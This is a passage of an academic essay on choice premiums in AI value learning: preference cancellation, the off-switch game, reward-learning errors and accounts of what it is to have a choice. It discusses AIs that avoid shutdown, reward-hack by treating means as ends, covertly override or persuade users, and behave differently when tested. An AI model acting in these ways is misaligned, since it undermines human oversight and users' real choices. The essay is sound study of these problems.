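The definition does not settle whether the robot counts as able to return if the cellar door opens only once in a thousand tries. A graded measure such as empowerment, which expresses in bits how much an agent's actions can affect its later situation, would avoid a sharp cutoff. The reward in the example depends on what the robot can do, but to protect Locke's man it would have to depend on what the man can do, which a robot can change by locking a door.

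### Putting it all into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility can reply to all these proposals by keeping the theory and describing the outcomes more fully. Bradley and Stefánsson attribute this reply to Broome, who argued in 1991 that if regret or fairness matters to someone, the description of a lottery's results should include it.

This restores consistency. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" become different outcomes, so Sen's guest can rank taking nothing above the first and below the second without violating condition α. Locke's man ranks "staying while free to leave" above "staying while locked in". The robot's state can record how the cellar door works, so an ordinary reward can penalise entering a cellar whose door locks.

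Koch and colleagues' theorem works in a similar way. In the tuberculosis case, they treat strong antibiotics chosen over no treatment as a different prospect from strong antibiotics rejected for weak ones. The doctor's three choices then involve six different prospects and do not form a circle. The preferences are transitive, but a doctor choosing between pairs of treatments will still give patients the same drugs as before.

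Without limits on how outcomes are told apart, the reply works for any behaviour. For every menu A, we can describe each outcome as "x, chosen from A" and give the value 1 to whatever the person picks and 0 to everything else. The person then maximises utility perfectly. A diner might order soup when the choice is soup or salad, switch to salad when the waiter adds bread to the list, and go back to soup when he adds cheese. This diner would count as consistent, and so would one who did the reverse. A learner that used the theory in this form could never identify a mistake or predict what its user would choose from a new menu.

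Longer descriptions also conflict with the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, which in effect requires that any outcome can follow from any act. "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" would have to be a possible result of a plan with no toss. Broome himself noticed this conflict. Jeffrey's theory has no such requirement, which is one reason Bradley and Stefánsson prefer it.

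Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference. This rule would probably stop the diner from treating soup as a new dish just because the menu lists cheese. But someone has to judge in advance what it is rational to care about, so a value learner would have to be given part of what it was supposed to learn. Bradley and Stefánsson also object that Broome needs a separate property for each puzzle, such as regret for Allais and fairness for Diamond. They add that calling a lottery fair doesn't explain what makes it fair. By contrast, they add only facts about what would have happened to the descriptions of outcomes, and preferences over these must still obey Jeffrey's axioms. One of these axioms implies that no proposition is better than the best way it could come true.

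Restrictions of this kind can make a function much easier to learn. With ten possible decisions that can each turn out well or badly, a standard utility function has 20 values, one for each decision and result. A counterfactual utility function has a value for each decision and each combination of the ten potential outcomes, or 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240. If it is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome, it needs at most 200. A learner might be able to estimate 200 values from trials, but such a sum could not represent the preferences of a doctor who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one.

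## What behaviour and answers fail to reveal

A learner must infer a utility function from data, and most data about people are choices from the options they had. Such choices provably contain no information about how much a person values having the options.

Let u(x) be the value of option x, and c(M) the extra value of having menu M to choose from. Suppose the person follows the usual model, with b measuring how reliably they pick the better option. The chance that they pick x from M is

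P(x | M) = exp(b(u(x) + c(M))) / Σ exp(b(u(y) + c(M)))

where the sum runs over every option y in M. The factor exp(b·c(M)) multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom, so it cancels:

P(x | M) = exp(b·u(x)) / Σ exp(b·u(y))

If a diner values soup at 3 and salad at 1, and b is 1, she orders soup about 88% of the time. That rate is the same whether she doesn't care about having both on the menu or would pay a week's wages for it, so observing more of her orders can't show how much she values having both.

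Only a value that belongs to the menu as a whole cancels in this way. Sen's dinner guest won't take the last apple because taking it would be rude. The rudeness lowers the value of that option alone, so it affects his choice.

Choices between menus reveal c. Suppose the diner knows she will order soup, and picks between a café that serves only soup and one that serves soup and salad. The first is worth 3 to her and the second 3 + c, so she picks the second with probability 1/(1 + exp(−b·c)). With b = 1, that is 50% if c is zero and 73% if c is 1. The learner can infer b·c from these choices and b times the gap between soup and salad from her orders at dinner, so it can express c as a share of that gap.

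Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a similar cancellation in a common way of training AI systems. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm uses their choices to fit a reward to each step. If the clips are the same length, adding the same amount to every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't reveal that amount, even though it can change how the trained system behaves. In one example, a robot loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. A fitted reward of +1 per step would explain the comparisons just as well, but the robot would then do best by avoiding the goal forever.

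### What years of peace leave open

A believed threat hides the defender's values more completely. Fifty years of peace contain no observation of the defender choosing between retaliating and yielding.

The challenger has the same problem. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes play in which everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that play reaches. Their beliefs about unreached branches can be wrong, and if the same play repeats, nobody observes anything that contradicts them.

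Suppose the defender would yield if attacked, but the challenger stays at home because it puts the chance of retaliation at 60%. The challenger would gain by attacking, so this is not an ordinary equilibrium, but it is a self-confirming one because the challenger never learns that the defender would yield. A defender who is bluffing, one who has bound itself to retaliate and one who wants revenge can all produce the same fifty years without an attack.

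A learner's conclusions from those years of peace depend on what it assumes about the challenger. If it assumes that the challenger knows the defender's preferences and reasons by backward induction, peace implies that the defender would rather retaliate than yield. If the defender was in fact bluffing, the learner will wrongly conclude that it prefers to retaliate. It is safer to assume only a self-confirming equilibrium, which lets the learner conclude that the challenger thinks retaliation is likely enough to deter it, but nothing about what the defender would do.

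Spending on weapons is a little more informative, because the country does choose it each year. It suggests that the country thinks being feared is worth the money, but it does not show whether the country would use the weapons.

### A helper that decides whether to ask

The same gap can appear in an ordinary household. An AI helper is 95% sure that its user wants option A. Choosing A when she wants something else does her 4 units of harm, and interrupting her to ask does 0.5. Asking would prevent a mistake 5% of the time, so its expected benefit is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. That is less than 0.5, so the helper chooses A without asking.

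Now suppose she also has a choice premium of 1. Asking her is then worth 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, or 0.7 after subtracting the interruption. Each time the helper skips the question, it estimates that she is 0.3 better off, but she is actually 0.7 worse off. Over a hundred decisions she loses 70 points, while the helper estimates that she has gained 30.

Her response to the option does not correct the mistake. She wants A about 95 times in a hundred and keeps it, as she would if her premium were zero. The helper learns about its own accuracy from the five bad picks. If it did ask her, she would answer "A" about 95% of the time whatever her premium, because c cancels.

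The helper makes this mistake more often as its predictions improve. Without a premium, it should ask only when its chance of error is above 12.5%, so a more accurate helper is right to ask less often. But with a premium of 1, it should ask even when it is certain of the answer.

A premium of 1 would be realistic if A is worth 20, since people gave up roughly 5% to make a choice themselves rather than leave it to a stranger. The premium for not leaving the choice to a coin was smaller, and here would be between 0.2 and 0.5. The helper should start asking once the premium exceeds 0.3, so the right policy may depend on whether the user sees the helper as more like a stranger or more like a coin.

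### Deference that depends on doubt

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more serious version of the helper's decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but does not know U. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

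If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could have either sign. When the action looks good on average, the gain from waiting is

chance that the action is bad × average harm if it is bad

which is the 0.05 × 4 that the household helper calculated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should make machines uncertain about their objectives, because a machine with such doubts has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

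In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) illustrates the size of this gain with an assistant, Rob, who may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If the range is −1 to 99, the gain from asking is only 0.005, and a fee of one cent could be enough to stop Rob from asking.

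Small imperfections matter more as the gain from asking shrinks. Suppose Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability n, and obeys whatever it hears. For the range from −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41n. If Rob mishears more than about 1.2% of answers, booking without asking is better.

Human error has a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

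Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² shrinks to zero, the first term vanishes, leaving only the loss from her overruling a robot that is sure it is right. A robot with no doubt therefore waits for the human's decision only if she never makes mistakes.

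Later work confirms that the argument depends heavily on these conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is only boundedly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the AI and the human exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. Neth adds that the argument treats waiting as a way of learning, but some reasonable agents do not always want to learn. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it.

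Designers also can't solve this by making the robot more doubtful than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it knew, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

All of these results leave out the value of making the decision oneself. In the game, the human receives U whether the robot acts alone or she approves the same action. If she also receives a premium of c for making the decision, the gain from waiting becomes Δ + c. In the hotel example with the range −1 to 99, a premium of 1 raises the gain from 0.005 to 1.005. Rob would then have a reason to ask Alice that did not fade as it got to know her, but it could not detect the premium from how often she approved its bookings.

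### Assuming options that were not there

The cancellation proof assumes that the learner knows which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when the learner does not know this. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that people like paying more for fewer peanuts in flashy packaging.

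The usual formula shows how strong this false evidence can be. Suppose the robot sets b at 2 and thinks the shopper is equally likely to value the flashy bag at 1 and the plain one at 0, or the reverse. If the robot believes that both bags were options, one purchase of the flashy bag raises its confidence that the shopper prefers flashy packaging from 50% to 88%. If it knows that the shopper saw only that bag, its confidence stays at 50%.

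Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of a robot being wrong about which options a person had. They used four simulated grids where the robot had to reach a goal without crossing too much lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best route from one set of options, and the robot interpreted that route as a choice from a different set. They measured how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the true set.

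| Best route open to the human? | Routes the robot assumed she had | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of hers, plus others | About 0 |
| No | All of hers, plus others including the best | 0.23 |
| No | Some of hers, plus others including the best | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. But the largest loss in the last row was almost 25. In that row, the robot could leave out every route worse than the one the human had picked, which made her choice look like the worst available. The robot then inferred that she wanted long routes through lava.

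A more realistic mistake was also harmful. In a fifth grid, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The robot lost about 0.67 by assuming she had considered and rejected a route that avoided lava but ended elsewhere.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming people have too many options, since this makes the worst errors less likely. The advice is sensible for learning which routes or peanuts people like, though it rests on simulated people and mostly random option sets. The advice is risky for learning whether people have the choices they want. A learner that assumes Locke's man can leave has no reason to unlock the door. If he would rather be at home, it will also conclude from his staying that he enjoys the company.

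### Mistaking a means for an end

Even a learner that knows what options someone had may misread why they chose one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) contains the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

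They use a three-state example to show how bad the results of a small confusion can be. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, and each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a stepping stone worth −1. From there it can go to the real goal, worth a large amount M, and then return to the common state. It can also stay on the stepping stone as long as it likes.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone a value of 5, a twentieth of the goal's value. Under this reward, moving on earns about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

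Ordinary training data can cause this confusion. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider what each step is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough such comparisons linking all the states, an algorithm that assumes people consider only immediate reward will learn the long-run value of each state, shifted by a constant. Something similar happened when researchers trained agents on human comparisons in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent climbed a ladder, which is a step towards a key, and stayed on the top rung.

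The same mistake could arise with retaliation, although Marklund and colleagues do not discuss it. Officials comparing two clips might prefer the one in which their country rehearses a counterattack, because rehearsals keep the peace. A learner that counts only what happens in the clip will assign a reward to the rehearsal. The result need not be as bad as in the three-state example, which requires a goal the agent can reach only rarely, because a country can enjoy peace every day. A standoff that a treaty could end is a closer match. An AI that earned reward for each successful show of resolve might prolong the standoff, because a treaty would leave it no more chances to earn that reward. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist that has the same reason never to cure its patient.

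In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a remedy that he and Marklund proposed. The learner scores each clip by its rewards plus the expected value of the position where it ends, and estimates both from people's comparisons. A rehearsal can then get credit for making peace likely without being treated as a goal in itself.

For the choice premium, the risk is reversed. Someone may want to choose for its own sake, while the learner treats the choice only as a way to get them a good dinner. Once the learner can predict perfectly which dinner they would pick, it will drop the choice as unnecessary.

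### When people judge by regret

The standard method assumes that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They imagine one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which the car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

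They proposed that people judge by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available at the time. For a step from state s with action a,

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the most the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first and behaves optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. Regret therefore takes unchosen actions into account even when the clip does not show them.

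Whether people judge clips by results or by regret changes what their comparisons can reveal. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and the alternative is a certain 0. Someone who judges clips by their results, without error, prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then be a bad idea. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe option when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best, but that comparisons based on total reward can fail to do so, as in the example of the robot that avoids its goal.

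They tested the idea on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who had learned to steer a delivery van around a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average prediction error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward. Guessing would score 0.69. Policies trained with the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often when data were scarce. With more data, both methods did well, though regret usually kept a small lead. The participants had learned exactly what each event was worth, which is rarely true outside an experiment.

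Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapted regret to chatbots. They compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on comparisons without a separate reward function. On one test of answer quality, a small model trained with regret won 37% of comparisons, adjusted for length, against 24% for DPO. KTO, a method based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, won 35% and did better than the regret method on some other tests.

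These results support regret as a training method more than as an account of human judgment. Other language models generated the comparisons, and language models judged the results. The mathematical tests used comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions.

People's answers also depend on how researchers prepare them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people answer according to a chosen preference model without changing what they wanted. Training people, or showing them the calculated totals or regrets, brought their answers close to whichever model the researchers chose. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings and not others. Training did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because people were tired. A learner therefore needs to know which question people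 thought they were answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most feedback on language models concerns single decisions, where the competing preference models largely coincide, so it is poor evidence of which question people had in mind.

Regret still doesn't measure the choice premium. If the diner gets the soup she would choose, her regret is zero whether she ordered it herself or the waiter brought it without letting her order. The formula compares what happened with the best available result, and she has that result in both cases.

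### Offering a choice of menus

The cancellation proof suggests a remedy, which is to let people choose how much choice to have. The household helper could ask once, "Should I check with you in future, or just go ahead?" Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its user has a premium of 1 and a 90% chance that she has none. Over the next hundred decisions, finding out would be worth 0.1 × 70 = 7 on average, which is more than the 0.5 she loses by being asked. A helper that is wrongly certain she has no premium will never ask, so it will never discover its mistake.

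However, her answer does not isolate the premium. She may want the helper to check because she thinks it makes more mistakes than it reports, or because her tastes change. In Kreps's restaurant example, the diner's uncertainty about her tastes alone made the larger menu worth 3 more to her. A learner that overlooked this would set c at 3 for someone who places no value on choosing itself. The lottery experiments avoided the problem by matching the options for each participant, which a helper can rarely do in daily life.

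Menu choices also lead to a regress. Choosing between two menus is itself a choice from a larger menu, and the value of having that larger menu cancels from the formula just as c(M) did. If the user likes being consulted about how often the helper consults her, her answer won't show it. Finding out would require offering her a further choice, about whether to be consulted on that. Most people would soon lose patience with such questions, so in practice the learner has to stop somewhere and assume that the remaining premium is small.

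### Asking for the whole plan

To learn what people would do in situations that never arise, an experimenter can ask them for a complete plan. Selten introduced this technique, the strategy method, in the 1960s, and Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used it in their experiment with dice. A defender would write down "retaliate" or "yield" in advance, and the experimenter would carry out the response only if an attack came.

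Asking the country for its plan fills the gap left by the fifty years of peace, but the plan may itself be a deterrent. A country that tells its AI "retaliate" might want revenge, or might hope that the challenger will hear about the plan. The AI could ask for two plans, one that the challenger will read and one that nobody else will see. A country that wants only to deter would write "retaliate" in the first and "yield" in the second, while a vengeful one would write "retaliate" in both. The method works only if the country trusts the AI to keep the second plan secret.

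A person also loses little, on average, by giving a wrong answer about an unlikely branch. Suppose yielding is better for the defender by 5, but the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. Writing down the wrong response lowers the defender's expected payoff by only 0.005. If the defender's care depends on what is at stake, the usual formula with b at 1 gives a 50.1% chance of the right answer, compared with more than 99% after a real attack. A defender who values looking tough at more than 0.005 has reason to write "retaliate" even though yielding would be better if an attack came.

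People may also answer differently when calm than when angry, as a referee warned about the dice experiment. For deterrence, it is not obvious which answer a learner should prefer. The angry answer predicts what the person will do, but the calm one may be closer to what they would want the AI to do for them.

The strategy method reveals nothing about the choice premium, c(M), unless the plan covers choices between menus. Even if a diner stated what she would order from every menu in the city, c(M) would cancel out of each choice because it is the same for every dish on a given menu.

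### Questions that nobody asks

Stuart Armstrong's proposal goes further, since it covers judgments that people have never had occasion to form. *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from the fact that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but a short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, can bring one up. The AI would estimate how the person would judge the matter if that prompt came before any other in, say, a given week. Prompts have to be short so they change the person as little as possible. "One-step" means that the question can be new to them, for example whether a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

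The AI could learn the premium directly this way. It might consider what Locke's man would think if a friend asked whether he would rather have spent the same evening behind a locked door or an open one. He does not need to have faced that choice, or even to answer aloud.

But according to the post, the answers will probably conflict depending on phrasing and timing, especially when the questions are new. "Would you mind being locked in?" and "Would you mind if a door you never used had been locked?" describe the same evening but could easily get different answers. A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them. According to the post's reply, they do a bit of both, and the pattern of contradictions is also informative.

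People also misjudge their own future tastes. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a follow-up post, describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes they will still want apples. If asked today which fruit they will want tomorrow, they will give the wrong answer. The post gives this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time. It adds that a person might have a more general preference for being able to follow their tastes as they change. This is a preference for keeping options open, and someone could state it truthfully without knowing which fruit they will want.

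The largest difficulty is that nobody would ask the person most of these questions, because there are far too many. The AI has to predict the answers from the data it already has. If that data shows only what people picked from the menus they had, the AI's prediction about the locked door will depend on what the AI assumed about c beforehand. The predictions cannot be evidence of anything until some people have answered some of the questions.

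## What it is, physically, to have a choice

Someone who minds a locked door wants to be able to leave, even if they stay. To respect that wish, an AI has to know what would satisfy it, which is hard to say because a person is a physical system whose choices the AI may predict well. Suppose an AI knows that Ines will pick A over B, and she does. What fact about the world makes it true that she could have had B?

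If the laws of physics are deterministic and someone picks A over B this evening, the state of the world this morning already determined that she would. Randomness would not obviously give her a choice. If a random event in her brain could have led her to B, she might have ended up with B by luck, which is not the same as having the choice.

### Five evenings with the same ending

Ines visits a library where an AI fetches the books. Tonight she might borrow A, a biography, or B, a novel that the library keeps in a back room. In every case considered here, she takes the biography home and enjoys it.

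| Case | What was true of B |
|---|---|
| Locked | The back room is locked and nobody has the key. Ines doesn't know this. |
| Override | The AI puts A on her desk before she asks. If she had asked for B, it would have told her that B was out on loan. |
| Early | The AI puts A on her desk before she asks. If she had asked for B, it would have fetched B. |
| Persuaded | Last week the AI talked her out of reading novels, so B never crosses her mind. It would have fetched B if she had asked. |
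| Unaware | The AI would have fetched B, but Ines doesn't know that the library has it. |

Early looks like a case of having a choice, while Locked and Override do not. The other two are harder to judge.

Override adapts an example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones decides on his own to do something. Black wants Jones to do it and would force him if he showed any sign of deciding otherwise, but Black never has to act. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is morally responsible for what he did, even though he could not have done anything else.

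If Frankfurt is right, Ines is fully responsible for choosing the biography in Override. But being responsible for a choice is different from having an alternative, and people can want both. An AI that checked only whether she had made up her own mind would find nothing wrong with Override.

### Had she asked, she would have got it

In the twentieth century, philosophers such as G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer defended a simple conditional analysis, on which Ines could have had B if she would have got it had she tried. Determinism does not threaten this analysis, because the claim is about a situation that never came about. The analysis also gives sensible results in three of the cases. Ines could have had B in Early, where she would have got it if she had asked, but not in Locked or Override, where she would have gone without it even if she had asked.

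The classic objection is that some people cannot try. In an example by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man avoids the red sweets in a bowl because they remind him of drops of blood. It is true that he would have picked up a red one if he had chosen to, but he can't take one because his horror makes him unable to choose it. A similar conditional is true of Ines in Persuaded, because the AI would have brought the novel if she had asked, but it had made sure that she wouldn't.

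List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adapts from Lehrer a logical version of the objection. If someone doesn't try to do a thing, and can't do it unless they try, then they can't do it, but it may still be true that they would have succeeded if they had tried. So "they can" does not mean the same thing as "they would succeed if they tried".

An override that acts earlier causes a different problem. Suppose the AI watches Ines's face and distracts her at the first sign that she is leaning towards B, until the thought passes. To imagine her asking for B, we have to imagine that the distraction failed. If the back room is open and the AI has no other way to stop her, she would have got the novel. The conditional therefore counts B as open, even though the AI would have prevented her from asking for it.

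Some recent philosophers appeal to general dispositions instead. List's counterexample is a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. The pianist keeps the general ability but can't play well that day. Similarly, a library that nearly always brings what its readers ask for has not given Ines a choice on the one evening when the door is locked.

### Possible for a person, though not for her particles

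List proposes to drop the "if" and say that both choices were possible for Ines, even in a deterministic world. On this view, what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world. Suppose two arrangements of the particles in Ines's brain, m1 and m2, amount to the same state of mind: she is at her desk and wants something long to read. By the laws of physics, m1 leads her to ask for A and m2 leads her to ask for B. Tonight her brain is in m1, so physics allows only A. But the description "at her desk and wanting something long to read" fits both arrangements, so at that level the evening can continue either way, and List concludes that both choices are possible for her as an agent.

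List defends this view against the objection that it confuses a vague description with a real possibility. He argues that psychology and decision theory explain human behaviour far better than particle physics does, and that they need sets of options to do it. Options that nobody takes can affect what people do, as the proposer's unchosen offer did in the ultimatum games. List concludes that if our best theories of people refer to unchosen options, we should accept those options as real, just as we accept electrons because our best physics refers to them.

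The state List describes includes the person's surroundings as well as their mind. In Locked, the description includes the lock, so no evening that fits it ends with the novel. In Override, whether B is possible depends on whether the description includes the AI's program. If it covers only desks, doors and books, B looks possible.

*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) objects that List gives up more than he admits. If Ines's brain was in m1, she could have picked B only if the laws of physics had been different, or if the past had been different so that her brain was in m2. Other philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism openly accept one of these two claims and try to defend it. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further and uses List's own assumptions to build a probabilistic model in which physical determinism makes it impossible for the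 agent to do otherwise.

These objections are serious for a theory of free will but less so for the library example. To find out whether a door would have opened, people try the handle on another occasion, even though the particles are then arranged differently. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that List's model works but doubts that it provides the kind of freedom that moral blame requires. That objection is also less serious here, because nobody is blaming Ines for borrowing a biography.

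An AI that predicts people well is a bigger problem for List. He concedes that if psychology itself were deterministic, people could not do otherwise in his sense. He sees little sign of this, since factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the differences in people's behaviour. He also points out that B can still be possible when a person is likely to pick A.

But suppose an AI learned to predict Ines without error from her tastes, moods and habits alone. On List's view she would then have no choice of book, even if every door was open and the AI was ready to fetch the novel. If the AI could predict her only from a scan of her brain, she might still have a choice. A library AI that used List's test could stop keeping B available once it knew her well enough, even though she would want B to stay available.

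List also draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued in 1977 that "can" carries an unspoken "in view of". A traveller can take the train from London to Paris in view of the timetable, but perhaps not in view of the fare. Ines couldn't have had the novel in view of the lock (Locked), the AI's program (Override), her opinion of novels (Persuaded) or what she knew (Unaware). In Early, only her preference for the biography stood in the way.

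On this approach, there may be no single answer to whether she could "really" have had B, but she can still say which of these obstacles she minds. Knowles argues in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that philosophers underrate this way of reconciling free will with determinism and often confuse it with the conditional analysis.

### "Could" as part of making a plan

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains "could" through the process of choosing. His model is a simple planning program, which starts from its present state and collects every state it finds a route to. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley "reachable". To compare its actions, it has to compute the consequences of each, including the ones it will reject. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that the label feels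 from the inside like being able to do something.

A person can therefore say truthfully that she could jump off a cliff, even if the state of her brain means she never will. She means that she would go over the edge if she chose to. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the "could" that expresses probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" states a risk, and doesn't mean that the speaker can have one whenever they like. An AI's forecast that Ines will almost certainly choose the biography is also an estimate of probability. It does not show that she would not get the novel if she asked for it.

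On Yudkowsky's account, Persuaded and Unaware are unusual because Ines's planning never reaches B. In Locked and Override it does, but the label is wrong because asking would not get her the novel. An AI could produce such a false label by lying to her about what was in the back room. If she wants a real choice, the label has to be accurate, which depends on what would have happened if she had asked.

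### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

Causal models offer an exact way to state what would have happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a situation by variables, each with a rule that gives its value from its causes. To find out what would have happened if Ines had asked for B, we set her request to B, ignore the rule that normally produces her request, keep every other rule and calculate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes such models among recent accounts of when counterfactuals are true. A simple model of the library is a chain:

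what the AI tells her → her opinion of B → her request → the book she gets

The lock and the AI's program also affect the last step. Setting the request to B gives the same results as the conditional analysis, but we can also change other points in the model. If we set her opinion to "B looks good" when the AI is watching her face, the AI distracts her and she never asks, so the model includes the interference that the conditional analysis leaves out. If we delete last week's conversation in Persuaded, she may think of the novel again. If we tell her about the novel in Unaware, she may ask for it.

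### Whatever she prefers, and whatever anyone else wants

The political philosopher Philip Pettit asks how many such changes an option must survive for a person to be free to choose it. He builds on Isaiah Berlin's reply to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a closed door is no obstacle to a man who doesn't want to go through it. If Hobbes were right, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which doors are open, not only on whether the one a person wants is open.

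Pettit adds that a prisoner can't become free by charming the warden into leaving the cell unlocked, because he would still depend on the warden's goodwill. A choice between A and B is therefore free only if both options stay open whatever the person might prefer and whatever others might want the person to do.

This makes Early less clear than it looked. Perhaps the AI would fetch the novel only because the company that runs it doesn't mind people reading novels, and the company could change its mind tomorrow. Or perhaps the library's rules oblige the AI to fetch whatever readers ask for, and Ines can enforce them. She would get the novel tonight either way, but Pettit would call her free only if the rules protected her this way.

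Critics object that this asks too much, since a large enough group of people could always stop anyone from doing anything. Some, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, would look instead at how likely others are to interfere. Pettit's own standard is that people should have enough protection to look each other in the eye without fear or deference. That is reasonable between citizens, but hard to apply to an AI that might be able to get round every safeguard.

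Applied to the library, the accounts give these answers to the question of whether Ines could have had B:

| Case | If we change her request to B | List | Yudkowsky | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | No | No | She labels B reachable, wrongly | No |
| Override | No | No, if the description includes the AI's program | She labels B reachable, wrongly | No |
| Early | Yes | Yes, unless her psychology allows only A | She labels B reachable, correctly | Yes, if the AI has to go on serving her |
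| Persuaded | Yes | Depends on how firm her new opinion is | Her planning never reaches B | Doubtful, because the AI worked on her preferences |
| Unaware | Yes | Only if she might come across it | Her planning never reaches B | Unclear |

### One record, two AIs

Override and Early can look exactly alike. In both, the biography appears on the desk, Ines picks it up and she goes home. As with Locke's two rooms, a recording would be the same for both, as would a log of every message. The only difference is what the AI would have done if she had asked for the novel, which is a fact about its policy.

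This fact has an ordinary physical basis. The AI's program is stored in a computer, and the program in Override differs from the one in Early. An engineer can copy it, send the copy a request for B and see what it does. This works even if the program is deterministic, because the copy receives a different input. So a complete physical description of the evening would include the difference, even though a record of what happened does not.

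Such tests are limited because an AI might behave differently if it could tell that the request was a test. The engineer also has to decide which requests to try, since an AI might fetch the novel for a polite reader but refuse an angry one.

The more predictable Ines is, the longer it can take for a real request to reveal an override. If she asks for the novel on one evening in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that a hundred evenings will pass without revealing which AI she has. If she asks on one evening in a thousand, the chance is 90%.

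The AI may also influence Ines's choice in Early. In Grüner and Rohde's lottery experiment, people took a lottery more often when it was preselected for them. If finding the biography on her desk makes Ines less likely to ask for the novel, the AI has helped make its own prediction true, even though it would still fetch the novel on request. In Persuaded, it made that request less likely more deliberately.

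### Which changes to her count

"If she had asked for B" covers many situations. Suppose B is a bottle of whisky and Ines gave up drinking last year. She might ask for it after careful thought, or in despair at three in the morning, or because a stranger on the phone told her to. Taken literally, "whatever she might prefer" includes all three. But she may have told the AI to refuse her at night, much as some of Toussaert's participants removed a temptation from their own menus. An AI that would refuse her then is carrying out her own earlier choice. None of these accounts determines whether her earlier or her later wish should prevail.

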